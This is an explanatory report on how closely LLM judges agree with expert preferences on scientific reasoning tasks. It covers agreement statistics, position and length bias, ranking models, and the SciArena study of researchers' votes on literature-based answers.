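# How far LLM judges diverge from expert preferences on scientific reasoning tasks, and why

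## How LLM judges work and how their agreement with experts is counted

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers to open-ended questions, usually answers from other language models. Developers use judges to rank competing systems or to check whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, because a judge can evaluate thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. An expert here is a person with research or professional training in the field of the question. A judge's measured agreement with experts depends on the judge, the format of the comparison, and how researchers treat ties.

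### Why a program cannot just compare strings

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by exact match, but this doesn't work for open-ended answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "The mutation increases binding to the receptor" and "receptor affinity rises in the mutant" describe the same finding but share only two words.

Older metrics loosen exact match by measuring how much a candidate answer overlaps with a reference, a trusted answer that usually comes from a person. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. It computes precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually averaged over runs of one to four words, with a penalty for very short candidates. ROUGE, built for summaries, in its basic form computes recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also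 occur in the candidate. Lin's *ROUGE* gives an example of what such counts miss. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each contain one of the three word pairs, so both score 1/3. ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards words in the right order, scores them 0.75 and 0.5.

Counting matching words works badly for scientific claims. If the first mutation sentence is the reference, a candidate that wrongly says the mutation *decreases* binding to the receptor matches six of the seven words, while the correct paraphrase matches two.

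Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced identical words with similar ones. A language model turns each word, in its context, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. BERTScore pairs every reference word with the most similar candidate word and averages the similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, c_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of words in the reference, $r_i$ the embedding of its $i$-th word and $c_j$ the embedding of the candidate's $j$-th word. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The same calculation in the other direction gives precision, and the final score combines the two. BERTScore handles paraphrase much better than BLEU. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", the kind of mistake BERTScore was designed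 to avoid. But a candidate can resemble the reference and still be wrong. Opposites such as "increases" and "decreases" tend to have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) add that BERTScore misses the nuances of a specialist field and the reasoning that needs expert judgment. For a new hypothesis, there may be no reference to compare against.

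### One judge call, step by step

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined two answers to a short biology question about what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves, and who named it. One answer lists transcription and translation and credits Francis Crick. The other repeats that text and rewords both list items without adding information.

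The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to let the order or length of the answers, or the names of the assistants, influence the verdict. The question follows, then answer A (the padded one) and answer B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which a program reads. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, two judges from 2023, picked the padded answer as more detailed. GPT-4 picked the plain one, citing the padded answer's redundancy.

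One verdict cannot show whether the judge responded to the content or to the slot, so the researcher makes a second call with the answers swapped. A judge that chose B the first time should now choose A, because the answer it preferred has moved there. If it chooses B again, it has contradicted itself about the content. Researchers call a systematic pull towards one slot position bias. Under Zheng and colleagues' cautious rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. Randomising the order instead takes only one call per comparison and balances the bias over many comparisons, but any individual verdict may still be biased.

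Position bias was severe in 2023. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 picked the same winner both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was deliberately hard, since even people can hardly tell some of these pairs apart. When one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, consistency rose to 98.8%. GPT-4 was also more consistent on mathematics comparisons (86%) than on those testing science and engineering knowledge (44%).

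Results from 2026 on the effect of answer order are mixed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers to 439 questions and found that five current judges, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, found a mean swap error of 31% across eight judges, with no judge below 24%. Its test is stricter in one respect, because it also counts a tie that becomes a win after the swap as an error.

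The task probably explains much of the spread. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on general chat questions and measured a position bias of 0.041, where 0 is none and 0.5 means always choosing the same slot. This is a net measure, so a judge that flips equally often in both directions scores zero. In *BayesJudge* (2026), on a dataset of summaries, order affected the same model's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. Length may matter as well. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave contradictory verdicts after the swap on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset of long outputs. Low position bias on chat questions is therefore weak evidence of low bias on research reports.

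### Pairwise, pointwise, with a rubric, with a reference

The biology example uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two answers to one question and picks the better one. This method is sensitive to small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for six systems to 190 for twenty.

In pointwise judging, the model sees one answer and gives it a number. This takes less computation than comparing answers in pairs, and the order of the answers can't affect the score. But a score of 7 has no fixed meaning. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on three scales. Averaged over all tasks, the models' scores agreed best with the students' on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale, even though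 raters could use fractions on every scale.

A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge checks an answer against. For an answer about the central dogma, it might give one point each for transcription, translation and Crick. The plain and the padded answer would then both score three out of three, so padding would not change the score. Rubrics can reintroduce order effects, because the prompt has to list the criteria and the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the scores so that each appears equally often in every position.

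Reference-based judging gives the judge a trusted answer or line of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could misjudge answers to a problem it was able to solve. Asked for the total price of some books, it correctly worked out $280. When it judged two wrong answers to the same question, it endorsed $295 and gave faulty arithmetic in support. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6, and showing it a reference reduced it to 3. GPT-4 had written those references itself in a separate call, so someone else has to supply the reference when the model can't solve the problem alone.

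In practice, LLM judges mix these formats. The Arena-Hard prompt, one of those that *JudgeBench* (2024) tests, has the model write its own answer before making a pairwise choice.

### Matching rate, chance and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the matching rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer the expert picked. Suppose an expert and a judge each give a verdict on 100 pairs (the numbers are invented):

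| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: A** | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| **Expert: B** | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| **Expert: tie** | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The judge and the expert agree on 28 + 28 + 8 = 64 of the 100 pairs, or 64%. Excluding every pair that either of them called a tie leaves 68 pairs. They agree on 56 of these, so the same verdicts now give an agreement rate of 82%.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how many verdicts are allowed and how often each rater chooses them. A judge that picks between two answers at random, with equal probability, matches the expert half the time, whatever the expert prefers. If ties are allowed as a third verdict, random picks match one time in three. A 50% baseline is therefore right only when ties are excluded and at least one rater chooses the first and second answers equally often. If the judge and expert both chose the first answer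 80% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. In the table both raters say A 40% of the time, B 40% and tie 20%, so $p_e$ = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36 and kappa is (0.64 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.44. Without ties $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.65.

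Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges in March and April 2026 and reported that raw agreement overstates kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark from Zheng and colleagues' paper. Part of that gap seems to arise because the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. Their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. At a chance level of 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70, but they report 0.511. The warning that raw agreement overstates kappa holds regardless.

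Neither number measures whether a judge gives the same answer the same score each time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, score 300 answers three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the correlation may not generalize, but the result shows that a judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people.

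### From single verdicts to rankings

Evaluations often aim to rank whole systems rather than judge single answers. The usual measure of agreement is then Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Agreement on rankings (system level) can be high while agreement on single answers (instance level) is mediocre, because errors that favour no particular system average out over many questions.

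To get a ranking out of pairwise votes, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each system a positive strength $s$ and sets the probability that system $i$ beats system $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With strengths 6, 3 and 1, the model predicts that the first system beats the second 67% of the time, the second beats the third 75%, and the first beats the third 86%. It makes that last prediction even if nobody compared the first and third systems directly. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve but put strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) used Elo ratings from 42,000 anonymous votes to rank chatbots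 on a public leaderboard.

The model can also account for position bias by treating display order as one more variable to estimate, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) describes. If the first slot doubles a system's odds, a system with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 86% of comparisons when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. A researcher can recover the true ratio of three to one from votes in both orders. The fit cannot separate good votes from bad ones, however, so if every voter rewards length, the strengths will measure length.

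### The 2023 result that made the method popular

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, coding and science. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 human votes on pairs of those answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. On a separate sample of votes from the public Chatbot Arena site, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 87% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement above 80%, the same level as between humans, became the standard justification for using an LLM judge.

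The paper calls its 58 raters expert-level because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. They were mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities, and they earned $20 for judging 20 questions. They received questions at random, so a historian might judge a physics problem. That panel is sensible for general chat, but GPT-4's agreement with it is weak evidence that GPT-4 would agree with a virologist on a virology question.

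Some of the pairs were also easy to judge, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better, so the overall agreement figure depends heavily on which models are paired. Raters gave a single verdict covering helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, so a pleasant, well-organised answer could win without anyone checking its claims.

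Better models have barely raised agreement with human votes on MT-Bench since 2023. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 rerun, the best judges reached about 85%, the same level as GPT-4 in 2023, and all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same judges ranged from 0.27 (Mixtral 8x22B) to 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6). Judges that agree similarly with general preference votes thus seem to differ widely in how well they identify correct answers.

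An early test with specialists found agreement well below 85%. In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions from their own field, then gave the same pairs to an LLM judge. On overall preference, the judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%. Because the judge had to pick a winner, chance agreement was roughly 50%, so these rates were 18 and 14 points above chance, compared with 35 points for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. How much of that shortfall is due to the judge depends on how often two experts in the same field would have agreed with each other.

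## What a matching rate can and cannot show: the arithmetic of disagreement

A matching rate of 68%, like the one for the dietitians, means the judge and the experts disagreed on 32% of comparisons. Some of these mismatches may come from the experts, because no judge can match them all if they disagree with one another. The judge may also weigh the criteria differently, for instance by giving more weight to completeness where an expert gives more to caution. Style, such as length or a confident tone, may affect its choices. It may also lack the information needed to detect a false claim.

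### What each source of a gap looks like in data

These explanations predict different patterns, but a study that collects one expert vote per pair can't reveal most of them.

| Source of the gap | Pattern it would leave | Data needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | Misses cluster on pairs that also split the experts | Several experts' verdicts on the same pair |
| Different weights | The judge matches experts on each criterion but not on the overall verdict | Separate scores for each criterion |
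| Style | The verdict changes when only the wording changes | Rewritten versions of the same answer |
| Missing knowledge | The judge accepts false claims, and accepts fewer when it has a trusted reference | Answers with known errors |

Without such data, the explanations are easy to confuse. A judge that fails to detect a false claim gives the same verdict as one that detects it but gives more weight to coverage. A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be responding to length, or to the extra evidence that longer answers often contain.

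Judges also vary at random, which lowers the matching rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes a model's output fairly random. Different judges agreed only 76% of the time. Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of the random variation, but not a consistent preference, such as one for the answer shown first.

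The gap that Li and colleagues found between their twelve graduate students and six models was systematic. Each group's average score was highly reliable, so random variation can't explain why the two groups agreed less with each other than that reliability would suggest. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the gap came from weighting, style or knowledge.

To find out whether disagreement among experts explains the gap between them and an LLM judge, researchers usually compare judge–expert agreement with agreement between experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the labels that LLM judges gave to 135 submissions. On whether a submission was valid, the judge's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.82, and kappas between pairs of experts ran from 0.82 to 0.91. The result was similar for the other two labels, so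 the judge added little disagreement beyond what already existed between experts. In Tiwari's study, by contrast, the nine human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so human disagreement can't account for LLaMA-3-8B's correlation of 0.275 with their average.

Agreement between a judge and a person can also be about as low as agreement between two people. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and a judge labelled whether a model held its position under challenge or gave way. On 30 items, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and a person. The paper attributes the low agreement more to ambiguous labels than to the judge, and most of the mismatches were indeed around the middle category, partial capitulation.

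That second observation is the better evidence, because a bad judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other. When two people pick different answers from a pair, a coin flip always matches one of them. On such pairs, a coin agrees with people half the time, even though the people never agree with each other. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found the same effect with real judges. In one dataset, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the majority label slightly better than people agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa).

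The results changed when Elangovan and colleagues split the items by how much the people agreed. On the 16% of items with the most disagreement, the judge scored 0.37 and people scored 0.04. On the 58% where all five people gave the same label, the judge scored 0.83 and people scored 1.00. The human score is perfect because these items were selected for unanimous agreement, so a fair comparison would need a sixth person. Still, the judge got 11% of these clear items wrong, which wasn't visible in the overall figure. They recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and contested items.

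### The highest matching rate a judge could reach

If experts disagree, how often could a perfect judge match them? Suppose every pair has one better answer and each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers who compared the same answers drawn from the scientific literature agreed 82% of the time. That gives $p$ = 0.90 for the probability that a researcher picks the better answer. A judge that always picked the better answer would therefore match a single researcher's vote 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% would be researchers' errors.

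The best judge in that study, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, matched 65.1% of votes. A judge that is right with probability $q$ matches an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

$$m = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

Setting $m$ to 0.651 gives $q$ = 0.69, so o3 would be right about 69% of the time, slightly better than its matching rate.

The same formula explains the 2023 MT-Bench result. The human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.89. GPT-4's matching rate of 85% then implies that it picked the better answer in 94% of comparisons. A judge can therefore match people more often than people match each other if it makes fewer errors than a single rater does.

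These estimates depend on three assumptions: that every pair has one better answer, which experts find equally easy to spot in every pair; that their errors are independent; and that the two agreement figures come from comparable samples.

**Pairs differ in difficulty.** Suppose 64% of pairs are so clear that every expert picks the same answer, and the other 36% are toss-ups where neither answer is better. Experts would agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups, which again makes 82%. But now the best possible judge also matches only 82% of votes, since no judge can predict a toss-up better than chance. O3's 65.1% would mean it was right on 74% of the clear pairs.

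These two cases are the extremes, so if experts vote independently on each pair, an agreement rate of 82% means the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. O3 failed to match about 35% of votes. Disagreement among researchers would account for 10 to 18 of those percentage points, and the judge for the remaining 17 to 25.

**Experts share errors.** Suppose experts vote as before, except that on one pair in ten a plausible mistake misleads most of them. They still agree 82% of the time, so their agreement rate cannot reveal the shared mistake. A judge that is always right would match only 82% of their votes, while one that makes the same mistake would match 90%.

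*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that when raters' correct answers tend to coincide, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement, counting each rater's agreement with themselves. For a large panel that agrees 82% of the time, this upper bound is 0.91, close to the 0.90 above. $p$ is best read as a maximum, because shared errors can only lower experts' accuracy below what we would infer from their agreement.

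**The samples differ.** The 82% comes from 400 comparisons that trained researchers repeated, and the 65.1% from a separate set of 2,000 votes without ties. If the people who cast those votes would have agreed with each other only 70% of the time, $p$ would fall to 0.82 and o3's implied accuracy would rise to 74%. Ties may have the opposite effect. The researchers probably had more than two verdicts to choose from, because the study reports a weighted kappa of 0.76, while 82% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.64. Excluding ties would probably raise their agreement, which would lower o3's implied accuracy to a little below 69%.

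### When averaging preserves a ranking and when it reverses one

Whether a judge's misses cancel out in a ranking depends on which system they favour. Suppose experts compare systems A and B on many questions and prefer A in 60% of pairs. Two judges have almost the same matching rate:

| | Matches votes for A | Matches votes for B | Matches overall | Gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even judge | 65% | 65% | 65% | 53% |
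| Skewed judge | 58% | 72% | 63.6% | 46% |

Out of 100 pairs, the even judge switches 21 votes from A to B and 14 from B to A. A has a net loss of seven votes but still wins. The skewed judge switches about 25 votes from A to B and 11 from B to A, so A has a net loss of 14 and drops to second place. The two judges' matching rates differ by only 1.4 points.

Even if the judge is equally likely to miss whichever answer the experts prefer, its misses shrink A's margin over an even split from ten points to three. Distinguishing a three-point margin from a tie takes about eleven times as many pairs as distinguishing a ten-point margin.

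von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a measure of this skew. It takes the change in A's lead over B and divides it by the number of misses. Experts give A a lead of 20 votes in 100. The even judge cuts this to 6 with 35 misses, a score of −0.40. The skewed judge turns it into a deficit of 8 with 36.4 misses, a score of −0.77. A score of zero means that the misses cancel exactly, and the extremes are −2 and 2. Few misses are no protection if they all favour one side: an error rate of 10% can turn a 54–46 win into a 44–56 loss.

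Skew can also exaggerate a correct result. In one example, human raters preferred one translation system to another by 24.1% to 18.6%, with ties making up the rest. Under COMET-22, an automatic translation metric, the same system won by 57.5% to 42.2%, a margin nearly three times as large.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both outcomes among current judges. Five models re-judged 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots, each with a vote from a user of Chatbot Arena. These voters were members of the public, so the study tests the averaging and not agreement with experts. In 23 pairings of chatbots, the human votes showed a clear winner:

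| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Correct winners among clear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

All the kappas are low, partly because the human votes included no ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Averaging removed nearly all of the disagreement for Haiku and Flash-Lite, but not for GPT-6 Luna, which favoured Anthropic's systems much more strongly than the voters did.

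More verdicts don't help in such a case. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Luna failed to settle on the human winner in 16 of the 23 pairings and Opus failed in 8. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to settle on the winner in 22 pairings, while in eight pairings it took 50 or more human votes. A judge can be steadier than the voters because single votes are noisy. If A's answers are always better but voters pick them only 60% of the time, a judge that always picks A matches 60% of votes and still gets the ranking right.

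Adding more judges is not a reliable fix either. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna together disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may sometimes have picked the worse answer, which would lead every competent judge to disagree with them. One vote per comparison can't separate these explanations, but several expert votes on the same pairs could.

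The choice of judge can therefore decide which system wins. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges were split between three different models for first place on MT-Bench. One judge, Qwen, ranked itself joint first, although the panel as a whole ranked it last.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

A disagreement can also arise without anyone making a mistake, a case we have left out so far. Suppose one answer about a drug surveys twenty studies briefly and the other analyses the two best trials in depth. A specialist might reasonably prefer either, depending on what the reader needs, but a form that requires a single choice doesn't record this.

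Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how much such a form hides. If anonymous votes on a pair split 50–50, every voter may be choosing at random between two strict preferences. Half may firmly prefer A and half B. Or nobody may have a preference, and the form forces them to guess. The votes look identical in all three cases, however many there are. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same people again shows how much disagreement is stable, because

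$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \text{the part due to stable differences between people}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one person disagrees with their own earlier vote.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, researchers disagreed with each other 18% of the time, but when they voted again two weeks or more later, they disagreed with their own earlier votes only 6% of the time. By this formula, about 12 of the 18 percentage points come from stable differences between researchers. Some researchers may have remembered their earlier votes, which would inflate that share. Even so, random slips seem to explain only a minority of the disagreement. Averaging more votes from the same researcher would not remove the rest, and some of it may reflect equally defensible views. In that case, o3's 69% measures how often it agrees with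 the more common view, which is not quite the same as how often it is right.

Forced choices can also make the worse judge look better. In another invented example, 70 of 100 pairs have a clearly better answer and the other 30 are open, meaning that either answer is defensible. When experts have to choose on the open pairs, they tend to pick the more cautious answer. Judge X gets 63 of the clear pairs right but usually picks the bolder answer on the open ones, so it matches the experts on only 6 of those. Judge Y gets 49 of the clear pairs right but also tends to pick the cautious answer, so it matches the experts on 24 open pairs. Y has 73 matches in total and X has 69, although X is much more accurate on the pairs that have a better answer.

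Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much this matters when researchers select a judge. They use "rating indeterminacy" to describe cases where a rater considers several ratings of an item correct. They built eleven rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge answered once by choosing a single option and once by giving a "response set" of every option that could reasonably apply.

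The judges differed widely in how they chose one option when several were acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that chose the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

Guerdan and colleagues then picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures and tested it on two practical tasks, filtering out bad outputs and estimating how common they are. In the final version, with nine commercial models, the judge selected by forced choices could be up to 31% worse than the one selected by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent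 with people's than Mistral Small's were.

The human response sets in these experiments were simulated, because the existing datasets contained only single choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied how often people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, across the range they had seen in the judges. The results show how badly selection can go wrong if people accept both options at those rates. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of ratings instead of the most common one, did nearly as well as response sets until the rate reached about 20 to 30%. The tasks did not include expert comparisons of scientific answers.

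The simplest remedy is to include a tie option and tell raters exactly when to use it. For the two answers about the drug, the instructions could ask for a tie whenever the choice depends on what the reader needs. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every verdict they would accept. Researchers who already have a large set of forced choices can keep them, because in the experiments, collecting both formats for just 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

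## Researchers' votes on answers drawn from the literature

The 82% and 65.1% in the calculations above come from SciArena, a platform where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two answers with citations to each, and vote for the better one. Most questions ask for an explanation of a concept (33%), the state of the art (25%) or open challenges (23%), such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise. Few questions have a single correct answer, so votes are the natural way to compare systems.

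### How SciArena collects a vote

The platform first uses a language model to turn the question into queries for Semantic Scholar, an index of over 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full-text papers. The search returns up to 40 passages and 20 abstracts, and a ranking model selects the best 30. Two models, drawn at random from a pool that numbered 47 by January 2026, then receive the question and the same 30 texts, and each writes an answer that cites them. Voters therefore compare how the two models used the same material.

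Zhao and colleagues also tried to remove differences in layout, because bold type and bullet points can sway voters. They told the models to write plain text, and another model stripped any remaining formatting and standardised the citations. The answers still differ in length, tone and organisation. Voters see the systems' names only after choosing the first answer, the second, a tie or "both bad".

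The first voters were 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. All were PhD or other graduate students, and 42 worked in engineering (including computer science). They count as experts by this report's definition, but probably few were senior specialists. The January 2026 version of the paper lists 20,832 votes under this phase: 9,107 for the first answer, 9,392 for the second, 1,746 ties and 587 for "both bad". The platform was also open to the wider research community. The Allen Institute for AI had counted 3,919 votes from 1,693 users by the time it retired the demo in July 2026.

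To check the trained researchers' votes, a second researcher from a closely related field judged 100 comparisons in each of four disciplines. Agreement was 87% in healthcare, 82% in natural science and in engineering, and 78% in the humanities and social sciences. The average is the 82% used above. Researchers repeated their earlier verdicts 94% of the time.

The check on community votes was weaker. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 50 votes each and could not assess 17 of the 150 because they did not know the subject. Of the other 133, they called 98 (74%) clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but open to dispute, and 12 wrong. The reviewers seem to have known how each vote went, and it is easier to find a vote reasonable than to reach the same one independently, so the 74% is not comparable with the 82%.

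### How well judges predicted 2,000 of the votes

For SciArena-Eval, their test of LLM judges, Zhao and colleagues sampled 500 votes from each discipline, excluding ties, with half for the first answer and half for the second. The judge reads the question and both answers, then picks an answer based on relevance, accuracy, clarity and use of citations.

| Judge (all from 2025) | Developer | Matching rate |
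|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | OpenAI | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | OpenAI | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 59.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Meta | 57.5% |
| Random choice | – | 50.0% |

Because the votes are balanced, chance agreement is exactly 50%, and o3's kappa is only 0.30. With 2,000 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but all the judges beat chance.

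The judges scored low partly because the systems were often closely matched, which also lowered GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench. By a rough estimate from the SciArena leaderboard, two systems drawn at random are typically about 80 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one a 61% chance of winning a vote. A rule that always picked the higher-ranked system, without reading either answer, would match about 61% of votes, or slightly more without ties. O3 read the answers and did only a few points better, and several judges did worse. Researchers who read the answers agreed with each other 82% of the time, so the answers contained a good deal of information that the judges missed or weighed differently.

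The judges also lacked some information that the researchers had. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that the human voters could open the cited sources, but the judges could not. In one failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, a user asked whether researchers had extended existing partnerships or formed new ones during the pandemic. Llama-4-Scout answered that they mostly extended existing ones, and cited a study of how emergency managers worked together during hurricanes. The answer's mention of emergency managers might make a careful judge suspicious, but the judge would need the source to confirm that the study didn't match the claim.

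The judge may also lack the asker's context. Another user asked for the difference between LCOE, the levelised cost of electricity, and LCOA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained LCOA as the levelised cost of ammonia and cited papers that use the term that way. Zhao and colleagues count this as an error because LCOA here meant the cost of abatement, the price of avoiding a tonne of emissions, although nothing in the question indicated that meaning.

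Public voters also mentioned citations most often when they explained their choices. The Allen Institute grouped 985 written explanations by theme, and 23.4% of the reasons concerned the quality of the references, such as whether a paper exists and addresses the question. Completeness and depth came next at 19.1%, then directness at 16.3% and structure at 13.2%. A judge could assess most of these from the answers alone, but it could only partly check the references. SciArena-Eval doesn't test judges with the 30 retrieved texts, so we don't know how many points access to them would add.

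The scores are also old. The January 2026 version of the paper ranks systems as recent as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its newest judge is GPT-5, from August 2025. A late-2026 model's score is hard to predict, since newer judges have improved greatly on JudgeBench but barely on MT-Bench. The 2,000 pairs are public, so anyone can rerun the test on a current model rather than rely on the 65.1%.

### What moved the researchers, and what moved the judges

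Judges and researchers may respond to different features of an answer, which would explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of length on the votes by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. They found a coefficient of 0.141 on SciArena, compared with 0.25 for the general users of Chatbot Arena. If both studies scale length the same way, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival wins 53.5% of votes on SciArena and 56% on Chatbot Arena.

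Researchers' votes depended more on whether citations supported the answer than on how many there were. For 3,000 votes, o4-mini labelled each citation as supporting the answer, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations raised an answer's chances of winning the vote (+0.155), while irrelevant and contradicting citations together lowered them by about as much (−0.154). The number of citations had little effect (0.039).

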